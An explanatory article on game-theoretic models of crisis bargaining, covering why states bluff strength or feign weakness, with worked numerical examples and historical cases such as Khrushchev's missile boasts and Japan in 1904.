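# Feigning Weakness and Bluffing Strength in International Crises

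## Why states misstate their power in both directions

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states in which either may go to war if they reach no deal. The dispute may concern a border, a weapons programme or the government of a third country, and what each side will accept depends on what it expects from a war. Much of that expectation rests on private information, which is what a state knows about its own power or will to fight that its rival does not, such as how good its troops are, where it plans to attack and how many deaths its public would tolerate. Political scientists study how states use this information largely through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

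States sometimes hide their strength, even though a rival who expects to suffer badly in a war will give up more to avoid it. The standard conclusion is that "it never pays to pretend to be weak", according to the summary of a US National Science Foundation grant for research on the question, reproduced in the grant database Grantome. The summary also gives a counterexample, in which China's leaders hid their strength before entering the Korean War in 1950 even though they would have preferred a diplomatic solution. Japan likewise hid the quality of its army from Russia before attacking in 1904. A theory of why states misstate their power has to explain these cases as well as ordinary bluffs, the claims or threats that make a state look stronger or more determined than it is.

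### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that fighting costs both sides lives and money. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand, so war is hard to explain between governments that weigh gains against losses. He modeled war as a costly lottery, in which both sides bear losses and the winner gets everything in dispute.

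Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to whichever holds all of it. The first state would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the first state and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the second. Both therefore prefer peace if the first state gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory, since that leaves the second with more than 0.3. These splits form the bargaining range, which runs from p − cA to p + cB, where p is the first state's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war. The width of the range is cA + cB, so as long as war has any cost, some deal is better than war for both sides.

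For this to hold, both sides must accept that there is one true probability of victory, neither side can be risk-seeking, and the stake must be divisible. Fearon thought all three conditions mild. The third seems the most doubtful, since some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. But governments can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues.

The 0.6 chance of winning reflects capability, the military means a state can use. The 0.1 cost also reflects resolve, a state's willingness to fight over the issue at stake, because Fearon measured the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. The same casualties therefore count as a smaller cost to a government that cares more about the territory. If the second state's leaders come to see the land as vital and their cost drops from 0.1 to 0.02, the most they will concede drops from 0.7 to 0.62, though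 neither army has changed. A threat works only if the rival believes the state has both the means and the will to carry it out. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is capability multiplied by will multiplied by the rival's belief in them.

### Why asking does not help

If a deal always exists, private information has to explain why states sometimes miss it. It can do so by making them disagree about their relative strength. Suppose the second state, knowing how good its new artillery is, puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the first still puts its own at 0.6. The first wants more than 0.5 of the territory and the second more than 0.6, so no split satisfies both.

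War can also happen when two states agree about their military strength but one is unsure of the other's resolve. Suppose the first state still has a 0.6 chance of winning and makes a final demand without knowing whether war would cost its rival 0.1 or 0.3. A rival with the lower cost accepts a demand of at most 0.7, and one with the higher cost accepts up to 0.9. Demanding 0.7 is therefore safe, while demanding 0.9 yields 0.9 if the rival is less resolute and a war worth 0.5 if it is more resolute. If the first state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is less resolute, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.74 on average, so it makes that demand and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war.

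Fearon did not think private information alone explained war, since both governments know that the other side knows things they don't, and both would gain from sharing what they know. But a government can't learn its rival's resolve by asking, because a less resolute rival would give the same answer as a resolute one. If declaring that it would fight brought the demand down from 0.9 to 0.7 of the disputed good, a state with no intention of fighting would declare it too, and the state making the demand would be right to ignore the declaration.

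Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because sending it carries no direct penalty and it matters only if it changes beliefs. Fearon proved that in his model an announcement like this changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. The proof covers only cases where the first state does not choose at random among demands. He suspected that the result holds more widely but could not show it. He also acknowledged that talk might matter between states that meet often enough to build reputations.

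On 21 July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

### Signals that cost something

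To convince its rival, a state needs a costly signal, an action so burdensome or risky that a weak state would not copy it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, describes Michael Spence's model of the job market, the textbook example, in which employers can see workers' education but not their ability. Able workers find education easier, so they get more of it. Employers pay educated workers more because the less able would find the same degree too hard to be worth the wage. The signals Fearon lists for states are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking a leader's standing at home on the threat. Many of these work because they raise the danger of war, which a resolute state fears less. Fearon concluded that a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it would fight one.

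In these models, a state's type is a characteristic its rival cannot observe directly, such as whether the state is strong or weak. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing only its own actions. How much the rival learns depends on whether strong and weak states act differently, which depends largely on how much a weak state would lose by imitating a strong one.

Now suppose the first state is the one with private information. It would win a war with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The rival thinks the two are equally likely, and war would reduce its payoff by 0.1. It would therefore concede up to 0.7 if it were sure the state was strong, up to 0.5 if it were sure the state was weak, and something in between if it were unsure. Mobilising the army reduces a strong state's payoff by 0.05 and doesn't change its odds of victory.

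| Cost of mobilising for a weak state | Who mobilises | Rival's belief, on seeing mobilisation, that the state is strong | Rival concedes | Kind of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Only the strong type | Certain | 0.70 | Separating |
| 0.15 | The strong type always, the weak type one time in three | 75 per cent | 0.65 | Semi-separating |
| 0.05 | Both types | 50 per cent, as before | 0.60 | Pooling |

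In a separating equilibrium, weak and strong states act differently, so the rival learns which type it faces. If mobilising uses resources worth 0.25, a weak state that mobilised would end up with 0.45, less than the 0.5 it gets by staying quiet. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike and the rival learns nothing from their actions. In a semi-separating equilibrium, a weak state bluffs some of the time, so the rival can neither trust a mobilisation nor dismiss it. This can happen when mobilising uses resources worth 0.15, because the weak state then ends up with 0.5 whether it mobilises or not.

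Sobel warns that signalling games usually have many equilibria, as this one does. Every row also has a stable outcome in which nobody mobilises, because the rival would infer nothing from mobilisation. Choosing among equilibria requires further assumptions, which account for much of the disagreement between models.

### Reasons to hide

Later writers often cite Fearon for the incentive to exaggerate, but he described the opposite incentive alongside it: "States can also have an incentive to conceal their capabilities or resolve". He gave three reasons. Disclosure might leave a state militarily exposed, it might spoil a first strike, and open willingness to fight might make the state look like the aggressor.

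In 1914, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg played down how firmly Berlin stood behind Austria, because looking like the aggressor could have cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. He even pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time backing down had become much harder.

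In 1904, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative military capability. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Fearon traces much of this gap to things only Japan knew. It had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. Russia, confident of its superiority, refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria through a year of proposals, though most historians think Japan would have settled. Japan could not easily correct Russia's estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe a statement about the quality of Japanese troops, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely.

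Fearon left this half of his argument unfinished, writing that the logic by which hiding capabilities leads to disagreement about power "has not been worked out". He also knew of no clear instance in which leaders took a rival's tough bargaining as a sign that its army was better than they had thought, though they constantly revised their views of its resolve. This is awkward for his argument. It is only one scholar's 1995 reading of the diplomatic record, but it suggests that hidden capability and hidden resolve may play rather different roles in real crises.

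### Does the rival's belief change the odds?

Whether a state can gain by looking weak depends on whether its rival's beliefs affect the state's chance of winning a war. In the example with the table, a strong state wins with probability 0.6 whatever its rival believes. It can expect a deal at 0.7 if it reveals its strength and a deal at 0.5 if it passes for weak, and war is worth 0.5 to it either way. Looking weak never helps in this case, because it worsens the deal without improving the state's prospects in war.

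Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, dropped that assumption and let the odds depend on how the rival prepares, which in turn depends on what the rival believes. A small change to the numbers is enough to see the effect. Suppose a strong state wins with probability 0.7 against an unprepared rival and 0.5 against a prepared one, and that preparing costs the rival an extra 0.1. Facing a state it knows to be strong, the rival prepares, and it still concedes up to 0.7 to avoid the fight. Facing a state it takes for weak, whose odds preparation would hardly change, it saves the expense and concedes 0.5. The strong state now has a real choice:

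| | Deal | War |
|---|---|---|
| Rival knows the state is strong | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Rival thinks the state is weak | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A strong state that behaves as a weak one would is making a feint, the opposite of a bluff. It does better to show its strength if talks succeed and to hide it if they fail. If the chance of failure is the same either way, hiding strength is the better choice once war is more likely than not. That chance would vary with the size of the state's demand, which Slantchev's model allows for.

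Neither assumption holds in every case. A rival with no time to prepare, or no means of countering what it learns, faces nearly fixed odds. Consistent with this, Green and Long's study of peacetime rivalry, *Conceal or Reveal?*, found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it has potential duplicates and when the adversary's ability to develop countermeasures is in doubt. Holmes, reviewing the study, adds that a navy can disclose its missile's range and keep the technical details secret. A state can therefore reveal and conceal at the same time, which the two-type models leave out.

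A strong state may also hide its power to avoid provoking a preventive war, even if it plans no surprise attack. In Fearon's account of preventive war, neither side has any secrets. A declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, when its rising rival will be stronger and cannot credibly promise to go easy on it. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Powell (2006) argued that disputes over supposedly indivisible stakes are commitment problems too. If the declining state cannot see the shift coming, it has no such reason to attack, so a rising state gains by hiding its growth.

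Single cases are poor evidence for choosing among these accounts. Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is therefore almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

Writers on crises have drawn four main conclusions about what a state should do with its private information. Most writers on signalling hold that a strong state should display its strength through actions a weak state would be unwilling to take. Slantchev holds that a strong state sometimes does better to feign weakness and fight an unprepared enemy. Others advise a rising power to hide its strength so that no other state feels pressed to stop it early. In Anne Sartori's model, states have a reason to tell the truth most of the time, because a government caught bluffing will find it harder to convince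 its rivals in the next dispute.

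## The case for displaying strength, and when a weak state bluffs

States win concessions when others expect them to fight well. In the earlier example of mobilisation, a strong state that cannot prove its strength gets 0.1 less of the territory than one that can, so it should be willing to give something up to prove it. A weak state already gains 0.1 from its opponent's uncertainty and would gain more by passing for strong. On the standard view, which Slantchev summarises before departing from it, strong states must convince their opponents that they are not bluffing, and only costly signals can do that.

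Displaying strength can do more than win a larger concession. A rival that knows what it faces can offer enough to avoid a war, so a convincing display can leave both sides better off. And once strong states routinely display their strength, a rival takes silence for weakness, so a fairly strong state that would rather save its money has to do the same.

The claim that only costly signals are credible is probably too strong. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) models disputes over two issues at once. A state that admits it would not fight over one issue loses leverage on it, so its rival has reason to believe what it says about the other. Even a claim that both issues matter has some credibility, because the state could have admitted that one did not. In one of Trager's examples, the rival initially puts the chance that the state would go to war unless it got its way on both issues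 at 36 per cent. After hearing that both matter, it raises its estimate to 69 per cent. At Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they were "not now talking about Laos", which let him sound firmer about Berlin. Trager agrees, though, that when only one issue is in dispute, the rival learns nothing from costless statements.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

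In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot recover whatever happens next, such as the money for a mobilisation. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down from a threat.

Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, uses one numerical example to explain both the case for displaying strength and when a weak state bluffs. A challenger can do nothing, which is worth 0, or threaten a defender. Getting its way is worth 10 and backing down is worth −10. War is worth −12 to a weak challenger, which therefore backs down if the defender resists, and −1 to a strong one, which therefore fights. The defender would rather give in than fight a strong challenger, but would gain by resisting a weak one.

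Suppose that threatening costs a strong challenger 5 and a weak one 11, and that neither can recover the money. The weak challenger never threatens, because victory is worth only 10 to it. The defender therefore believes every threat and gives in, and there is no war. If the cost to the weak challenger is only 7, a successful bluff leaves it with 3, so it sometimes bluffs. The defender then resists 15 per cent of threats, compared with half when threatening is free, and the risk of war falls in the same proportion. The spending makes threats more credible because a weak challenger is less willing to spend, although it does not change what either type would do if the defender resisted.

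Tying hands does change what a challenger would do. If a public threat adds a penalty of 6 for backing down, retreat is worth −16 and even the weak challenger would rather fight. A defender that would rather give in than fight any war now gives in to both types of challenger. These penalties are known as audience costs. Voters may remove a leader who backs down, generals may stage a coup, and allies may stop relying on the country.

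*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition. Each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the confrontation goes on. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage, since their leaders answer to a wider public. More surprisingly, publicly observable measures of military power have no direct effect on which side backs down once a crisis has begun, presumably because both governments took them into account before entering it. On this account, a parade or a published missile count affects which crises start more than how they end.

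In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but at a greater risk of war. Slantchev illustrates the risk with a weak challenger that sees a two-thirds chance that the defender is weak and will give in, and a one-third chance that it is strong and will fight. War with a strong defender has a payoff of −15 for the challenger, but threatening still has an average payoff of about 1.7, which is better than doing nothing. The challenger therefore ties its hands by making the threat in public. One time in three, it ends up in a war that it would have backed out of had the threat not been public. Slantchev also notes that an autocrat may not understand why a democratic leader cannot retreat, and that a public threat may leave the rival unable to retreat without losing face.

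He regards mobilisation as a mixture of the two methods. It costs money whatever happens, and it makes war more attractive to the state that mobilises and, unlike audience costs, less attractive to the rival. In his example, a strong defender that would resist any public threat gives in to a mobilised army, because the preparations have lowered what it can expect from fighting.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states tie their hands at all. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought American governments did this throughout the Cold War, through alliance treaties, small garrisons whose deaths would force a wider intervention, and deliberate risks of accidental escalation. Reiter argues from the crises of that period that leaders avoided binding themselves because they feared being dragged into the wrong war more than they feared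 that others would doubt them. If he is right, the logic of tied hands still holds, but most real threats leave the leader a way out, and a weak state can imitate threats of that kind.

### How often a weak state bluffs

In a hypothetical crisis with made-up payoffs, a state threatens a target, which can concede or resist. If the target concedes, it loses 1 and the threatening state gains 1. If it resists a strong state, the two go to war and the target loses 1.5. If it resists a weak state, it loses nothing, because the weak state was bluffing and backs down.

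The target's choice depends on how many threats are bluffs. If all of them are real, the target loses 1.5 by resisting and 1 by conceding, so it concedes. If half are bluffs, it loses 0.75 on average by resisting, so it resists. If exactly a third are bluffs, its average loss from resisting is two-thirds of 1.5, which is 1, so it is indifferent.

Now suppose that 40 per cent of states are strong and always threaten. If the other 60 per cent never bluffed, the target would believe every threat, and weak states would gain by bluffing. But if all of them bluffed, the target would resist every threat, and bluffing would no longer help them. The outcome is stable when weak states bluff a third of the time. Of every 100 states, 40 then make real threats and 20 bluff, so a third of all threats are bluffs.

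How often the target resists depends on how much a bluffer loses when it is caught. This loss, c, may include some of its credibility in later disputes. A weak state that bluffs gains 1 if the target concedes and loses c if the target resists, so it is indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet when the target resists with probability 1/(1 + c).

| Loss to a caught bluffer (c) | Target resists | Weak states bluff | Crises that end in war |
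|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/3 of threats | 1/3 of the time | 27 per cent |
| 1 | 1/2 of threats | 1/3 of the time | 20 per cent |
| 3 | 1/4 of threats | 1/3 of the time | 10 per cent |

A heavier penalty discourages bluffing only at first. If c rose from 0.5 to 3 while the target went on resisting two-thirds of threats, no weak state would bluff. But every threat would then be real, so the target would stop resisting, and bluffing would become worthwhile again. The process settles only when the target resists a quarter of threats, a drop just large enough to offset the heavier penalty. The target's own calculation determines the share of bluffs, and the penalty is not part of it. Strong states get most of the benefit of the heavier penalty because they face less resistance. Similarly, with Slantchev's sunk costs, raising the cost of a threat from nothing to 7 leaves the weak challenger bluffing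 exactly as often as before.

The cost of war to the target does change how often weak states bluff. If fighting a strong state cost the target 2, it would concede as long as no more than half of all threats were bluffs, and weak states would bluff two-thirds of the time. At 2.5 or more, every weak state could threaten and the target would still concede. Weak states should therefore bluff most when calling the bluff is most dangerous, which makes nuclear weapons a natural subject for bluffs.

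This seems at odds with Fearon's 1997 model, in which leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. The most likely explanation is that the illustration holds c, the penalty for backing down, fixed. A strong state that could choose its own penalty would raise it, since a higher penalty makes the rival less likely to resist and a state that means to fight never incurs it. A weak state that accepted a large enough penalty would rather fight than back down, so its threat would no longer be a bluff. Bluffing is then possible only if a leader cannot raise the penalty at will or the rival cannot see how large it is.

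### Khrushchev's missiles, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A few weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Khrushchev immediately began making claims that went beyond these achievements. That August he announced that Soviet ICBMs could reach "any part of the globe", according to the history website Weapons and Warfare. In November he told an American reporter that his country was ahead in missiles and proposed a contest to prove it (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009, *Nikita Khrushchev challenges United States to a missile "shooting match"*). On 5 February 1959 he declared that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. He also bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according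 to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

Soviet forces put their first ICBM on duty in January 1960 and had deployed two by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, counted four launchers in mid-1960 and still four a year later. The rocket was powerful and reliable but a poor weapon, because crews could not keep its fuel in the tanks for long and each site needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model.

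Parkinson and Potter set the American forecast of February 1960 beside the numbers that analysts worked out later in the decade:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Forecast, all agencies | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Forecast, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Khrushchev's words account for part of this error. A CIA paper of June 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. But the forecasts rested mainly on continued rocket tests, from which analysts inferred that the Soviet Union meant to deploy the rocket widely. The tests were a costly signal, since a country without the technology could not have carried them out. They showed that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM, but not how many it had built. Khrushchev's boasts filled that gap, and Soviet secrecy kept anyone from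 checking them.

Some evidence suggested otherwise. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959 but counted only 25, so it stopped believing that the Soviet Union was running a crash missile programme. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. The agencies attributed this to the large areas that American U-2 spy planes had not yet photographed. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

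American politics reinforced the belief in a Soviet missile lead. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a coming "gap" whose worst years would be 1960 to 1964, and he repeated the warning in his presidential campaign. The Air Force, whose forecasts were nearly always the highest, stood to gain from a larger American missile programme. When defence officials switched in January 1960 from estimating what the Soviet Union could build to what it probably would build, senators accused them of changing the standard.

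The bluff failed once the United States could count Soviet missiles itself. The CORONA reconnaissance satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM programme hardly existed yet. As late as June, US intelligence agencies' estimates of current Soviet strength ran from "a few" launchers to at least 120. After satellite photographs identified two ICBM complexes that summer, the agencies cut the figure in September to between 10 and 25 (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961), which was still too high. They also noted that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so Soviet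 claims were much less hollow for Bonn or Paris than for Washington.

Four days after the agencies finished the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the maximum was now "well under 50". The official announcement came on 21 October 1961, in the *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1961), which Gilpatric gave to a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Time reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded by March 1961 that the gap favoured the United States. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War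 and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalled that one purpose of the speech was to influence the Soviet Union in the dispute over access to Berlin. A weaker state could have made the same claim, but Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had and could see that the Americans were no longer guessing.

It is hard to find a concession that the boasts won. In the first half of 1959, while the CIA was accepting Khrushchev's production claims, he was demanding a German peace treaty on Soviet terms within six months. NATO refused and the deadline lapsed. This counts against the simplest form of the standard view, since Washington believed in Soviet strength and gave up nothing over Berlin. Americans could believe he had the missiles without believing he would use them, and even Kennedy, in his alarmed speech of 1958, granted that the United States would keep the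 means to annihilate the Soviet Union. Khrushchev may have wanted something less specific. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he said that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". If he hoped to deter an attack, nobody can show whether the boasts helped, because there is no sign that one was coming.

Bluffing strength can lead the target to arm. In the illustration, the target can only concede or resist, and at the balance point it loses 1 either way. If it could also build weapons to remove the danger, it would do so whenever that meant losing less than 1, and the more real the threat looked, the more worthwhile the weapons would seem. Khrushchev claimed a missile lead the Soviet Union did not have, and within five years it was much further behind than most Americans had ever feared their own country would be. During the Cuban missile crisis in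 October 1962, the United States had 170 ICBMs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had had 38 launchers that summer.

The bluff was only one cause of the build-up, and American fears outlasted its exposure. In the September 1961 estimate that the State Department published, the agencies still expected Soviet leaders to want several hundred launchers within a few years, and the Air Force alone thought they already had about 50. The Air Force and many in Congress wanted a larger American force in any case. Khrushchev gave them an argument that was hard to answer before the satellite photographs came in, since anyone who doubted the gap had to explain why the Soviet leader kept announcing it.

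## The case for feigning weakness to gain surprise

Khrushchev's boasts gave Americans a reason to build more missiles. A rival that believes a truthful display of strength may also use the remaining time to prepare for war. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) centres on this reaction. China's secret entry into the Korean War prompted the work, but the model applies whenever a failed threat leaves the target better able to resist.

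### One demand and a decision to arm

In the model, a state and its rival dispute a prize worth 1. The state knows whether it is strong or weak, but the rival knows only how likely each is. The state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of the prize. If the rival accepts, the dispute ends. If the rival refuses, it decides whether to pay for extra forces or fight with what it has, and then war follows. The size of the demand is the only clue the rival gets about the state's strength.

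The rival's extra forces lower the state's chance of winning. Slantchev assumes that they lower it more when the state is strong, and that only then are they worth the expense. Suppose arming costs the rival 0.10 and lowers a strong state's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.55, but a weak state's only from 0.30 to 0.25. Arming is then worth the cost against a strong state, where it improves the rival's chance by 0.25, but not against a weak one, where it improves it by only 0.05.

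The assumption suits a state whose strength comes from something an enemy could counter if it knew about it, such as an army gathering within reach of enemy aircraft. It is less plausible for a state whose strength comes from a large population and many factories, because a rival can do little about those at short notice.

A rival that is unsure what it faces has to average over the two possibilities. If it puts the chance that the state is strong at q, arming improves its odds by 0.25q + 0.05(1 − q), which exceeds the cost of 0.10 once q passes 0.25. In general, the rival arms when q is above

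q_a = (k − b_w) / (b_s − b_w)

where k is the cost of arming, and b_w and b_s are the fall in the weak and the strong state's chance of winning when the rival arms.

### Why a strong state sometimes asks for less

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the state is strong. In what Slantchev calls a feint equilibrium, a weak state always makes a low demand, while a strong state sometimes makes the same low demand and sometimes a much higher one.

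Of every 100 states, 60 are weak and 40 are strong, and the weak ones all make the low demand. If the strong states always made it too, 40 per cent of low demands would come from strong states. That is above the 25 per cent at which the rival arms, so the rival would prepare before fighting and the strong states would gain no surprise. Strong states can therefore feign weakness only half the time. Then 20 of the 80 states making the low demand are strong, which is exactly 25 per cent.

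Only strong states make the high demand, so making it reveals strength. The rival would concede a large share to avoid fighting a strong state, but if it always conceded, weak states would make the high demand too. So it often refuses, and it arms whenever it does. The rival refuses the two demands at rates that make them equally valuable to a strong state, which is therefore willing to switch between them.

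The state's gain from hiding depends on how much war costs. The table compares a war that costs each side 0.10 with one that costs each 0.02.

| | Costly war (0.10 each) | Cheap war (0.02 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | 0.525 | 0.445 |
| How often the rival refuses it | Never | 30 per cent, without arming |
| High demand | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| How often the rival refuses it | 75 per cent, and it arms | About 89 per cent, and it arms |
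| Value of war to a strong state, rival unprepared | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Value of war to a strong state, rival prepared | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Wars per 100 crises | 15 | 42 |
| Wars in which a strong state surprises its rival | 0 | 6 |

When war is costly, the rival would concede 0.40 to a state it knew to be weak, which is the state's 0.30 chance of winning plus the rival's cost of 0.10. A one-in-four chance that the state is strong raises this concession to 0.525. A strong state that demands 0.75 instead gets it a quarter of the time and otherwise fights a prepared enemy for a payoff of 0.45, so its average payoff is also 0.525. In this case, feigning weakness spares the strong state a dangerous confrontation but never catches the rival by surprise, because the rival always accepts the demand for 0.525.

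That result depends partly on which equilibrium Slantchev chooses. The same numbers also allow equilibria in which the rival sometimes refuses the low demand, and he sets these aside as inferior. A strong state would prefer them, because surprising the rival gives it a payoff of 0.70. But weak states would lose more than strong ones gained, so the average payoff across both is lower.

When the costs of war are low, a strong state feigns weakness to gain surprise. The low demand now yields only 0.445 if the rival accepts it, less than the 0.53 a strong state could expect from fighting even a prepared enemy. A strong state makes the low demand only because the rival may refuse and then fight unprepared, which is worth 0.78 to the strong state. With a 30 per cent chance of refusal, the low demand is worth about 0.55 on average. The high demand is worth the same if the rival refuses it 89 per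 cent of the time.

Even then, few of the wars are surprises. Weak states fight 18 of the 42 wars, all after an unarmed rival refuses a low demand. An unarmed rival faces a strong state in only 6. A rival that refuses a low demand without arming is therefore right that its opponent is weak three times out of four, so a government can be surprised without having misread the evidence.

The 30 per cent figure is one of many that would work. The formula in Slantchev's 2009 draft, repeated in the published article, allows any refusal rate between about 25 and 76 per cent in this example, but the upper part of that range seems to be a mistake. The more often the rival refuses the low demand, the better that demand is for a strong state, so the rival must accept the high demand more often to keep the strong state indifferent between the two. Above a refusal rate of about 40 per cent, the high demand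 becomes attractive to weak states too, and the equilibrium breaks down. Slantchev's proof checks for this problem only in the case where the rival never refuses the low demand. The corrected range, about 25 to 40 per cent, still allows strong states to feign weakness.

The model also has equilibria in which weak states bluff and strong states never hide. Slantchev prefers the feint because a bluffing equilibrium requires the rival to reject any larger demand outright, which stops strong states from distinguishing themselves by demanding more. If the risk of refusal rises steadily with the size of the demand, which seems more realistic, the bluffing equilibria disappear. This argument is reasonable, but it means the model shows only that feints are possible, not that they must occur.

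### Why a more valuable surprise makes feints rarer

In the model, states feign weakness less often when surprise is worth more, contrary to what one would expect. Suppose a strong state's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The rival now loses more by being unprepared, so it arms at a lower level of suspicion, once it sees a 17 per cent chance that the state is strong. Strong states must then feign weakness less often to keep suspicion below that level, and the share that do so falls from half to 30 per cent.

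| Change to the example | Rival arms above this chance that the state is strong | Strong states that feint |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Strong state wins 0.90 against an unprepared rival | 17 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Strong state wins 0.60 against a prepared rival | 33 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Arming costs the rival 0.12 | 35 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Rival starts at 50 per cent instead of 40 | 25 per cent | 33 per cent |

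The third row is nearly as odd, since a strong state that would do better in an open fight is more inclined to hide its strength, again because its rival gains less from arming and so arms less readily. Slantchev's wording on the last row is confusing. He writes that a more pessimistic rival makes feints more likely, but under his formula feints become rarer as the rival grows more convinced that the state is strong.

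The rule that a more valuable surprise makes feints rarer depends on how much the rival knows. In the model, the rival is unsure whether the state is strong but knows exactly how much damage a strong state could do by surprise. In 1904, however, Russia did not know how good a Japanese army could be. A rival that underestimates the danger of surprise has no reason to take extra precautions, so a more valuable surprise could well make feints more common. The rule probably holds best for threats that both sides understand, such as a familiar invasion route.

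Famous cases are a poor test of this argument. Historians remember surprise attacks that did great damage, but those attacks are little help in estimating how often states that could have attacked by surprise chose to show their strength instead.

### When both sides choose how hard to fight

In the simple version, only the rival adjusts its forces after talks fail, and Slantchev assumes the harm this does to a strong state. In a second version, both sides choose their effort at the same time. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and a strong state is one that can produce effort cheaply. If a weak state would not find it worth fighting at all, war is worth this much to a strong state:

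(c₁ / (c₁ + q·c₂))²

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of effort that the state and its rival can buy for a given sum, and q is the rival's belief that the state is strong. If c₁ = c₂, war is worth 0.25 to the state when the rival is certain the state is strong (q = 1), and 0.44 when the rival thinks the chances of this are even (q = 0.5). War is worth less in the first case because the rival is more worried and fights harder, so the state has to spend more to keep up.

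Slantchev names this result after Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese military writer, who advised commanders to "pretend to be weak" so that the enemy would grow arrogant. The result strengthens the simple model, because a strong state's reason to hide now follows from both sides' sensible choices about effort. But the published version of this second model has no surprise, because the rival always accepts the low demand. Slantchev found that with this formula he could not get a weak state to accept the risk of refusal in the cases where a strong state would prefer to fight. He thought the choice of formula was responsible, and he left out the proof.

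An earlier version of Slantchev's model, presented in slides from 2008, did include surprise. In his example, each side was unsure of the other's strength. The state could demand 0.45 or 0.91 of the prize, and the rival refused the low demand 27 per cent of the time and the high one 70 per cent. War was worth 0.31 to a strong state after the low demand and 0.20 after the high one. In the published article he dropped the uncertainty about the rival's strength, explaining that it complicated the algebra and added nothing significant. But it seems to matter a good deal for a theory of surprise, since it means some rivals are strong enough to refuse even a modest demand.

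### What a rival can infer from silence

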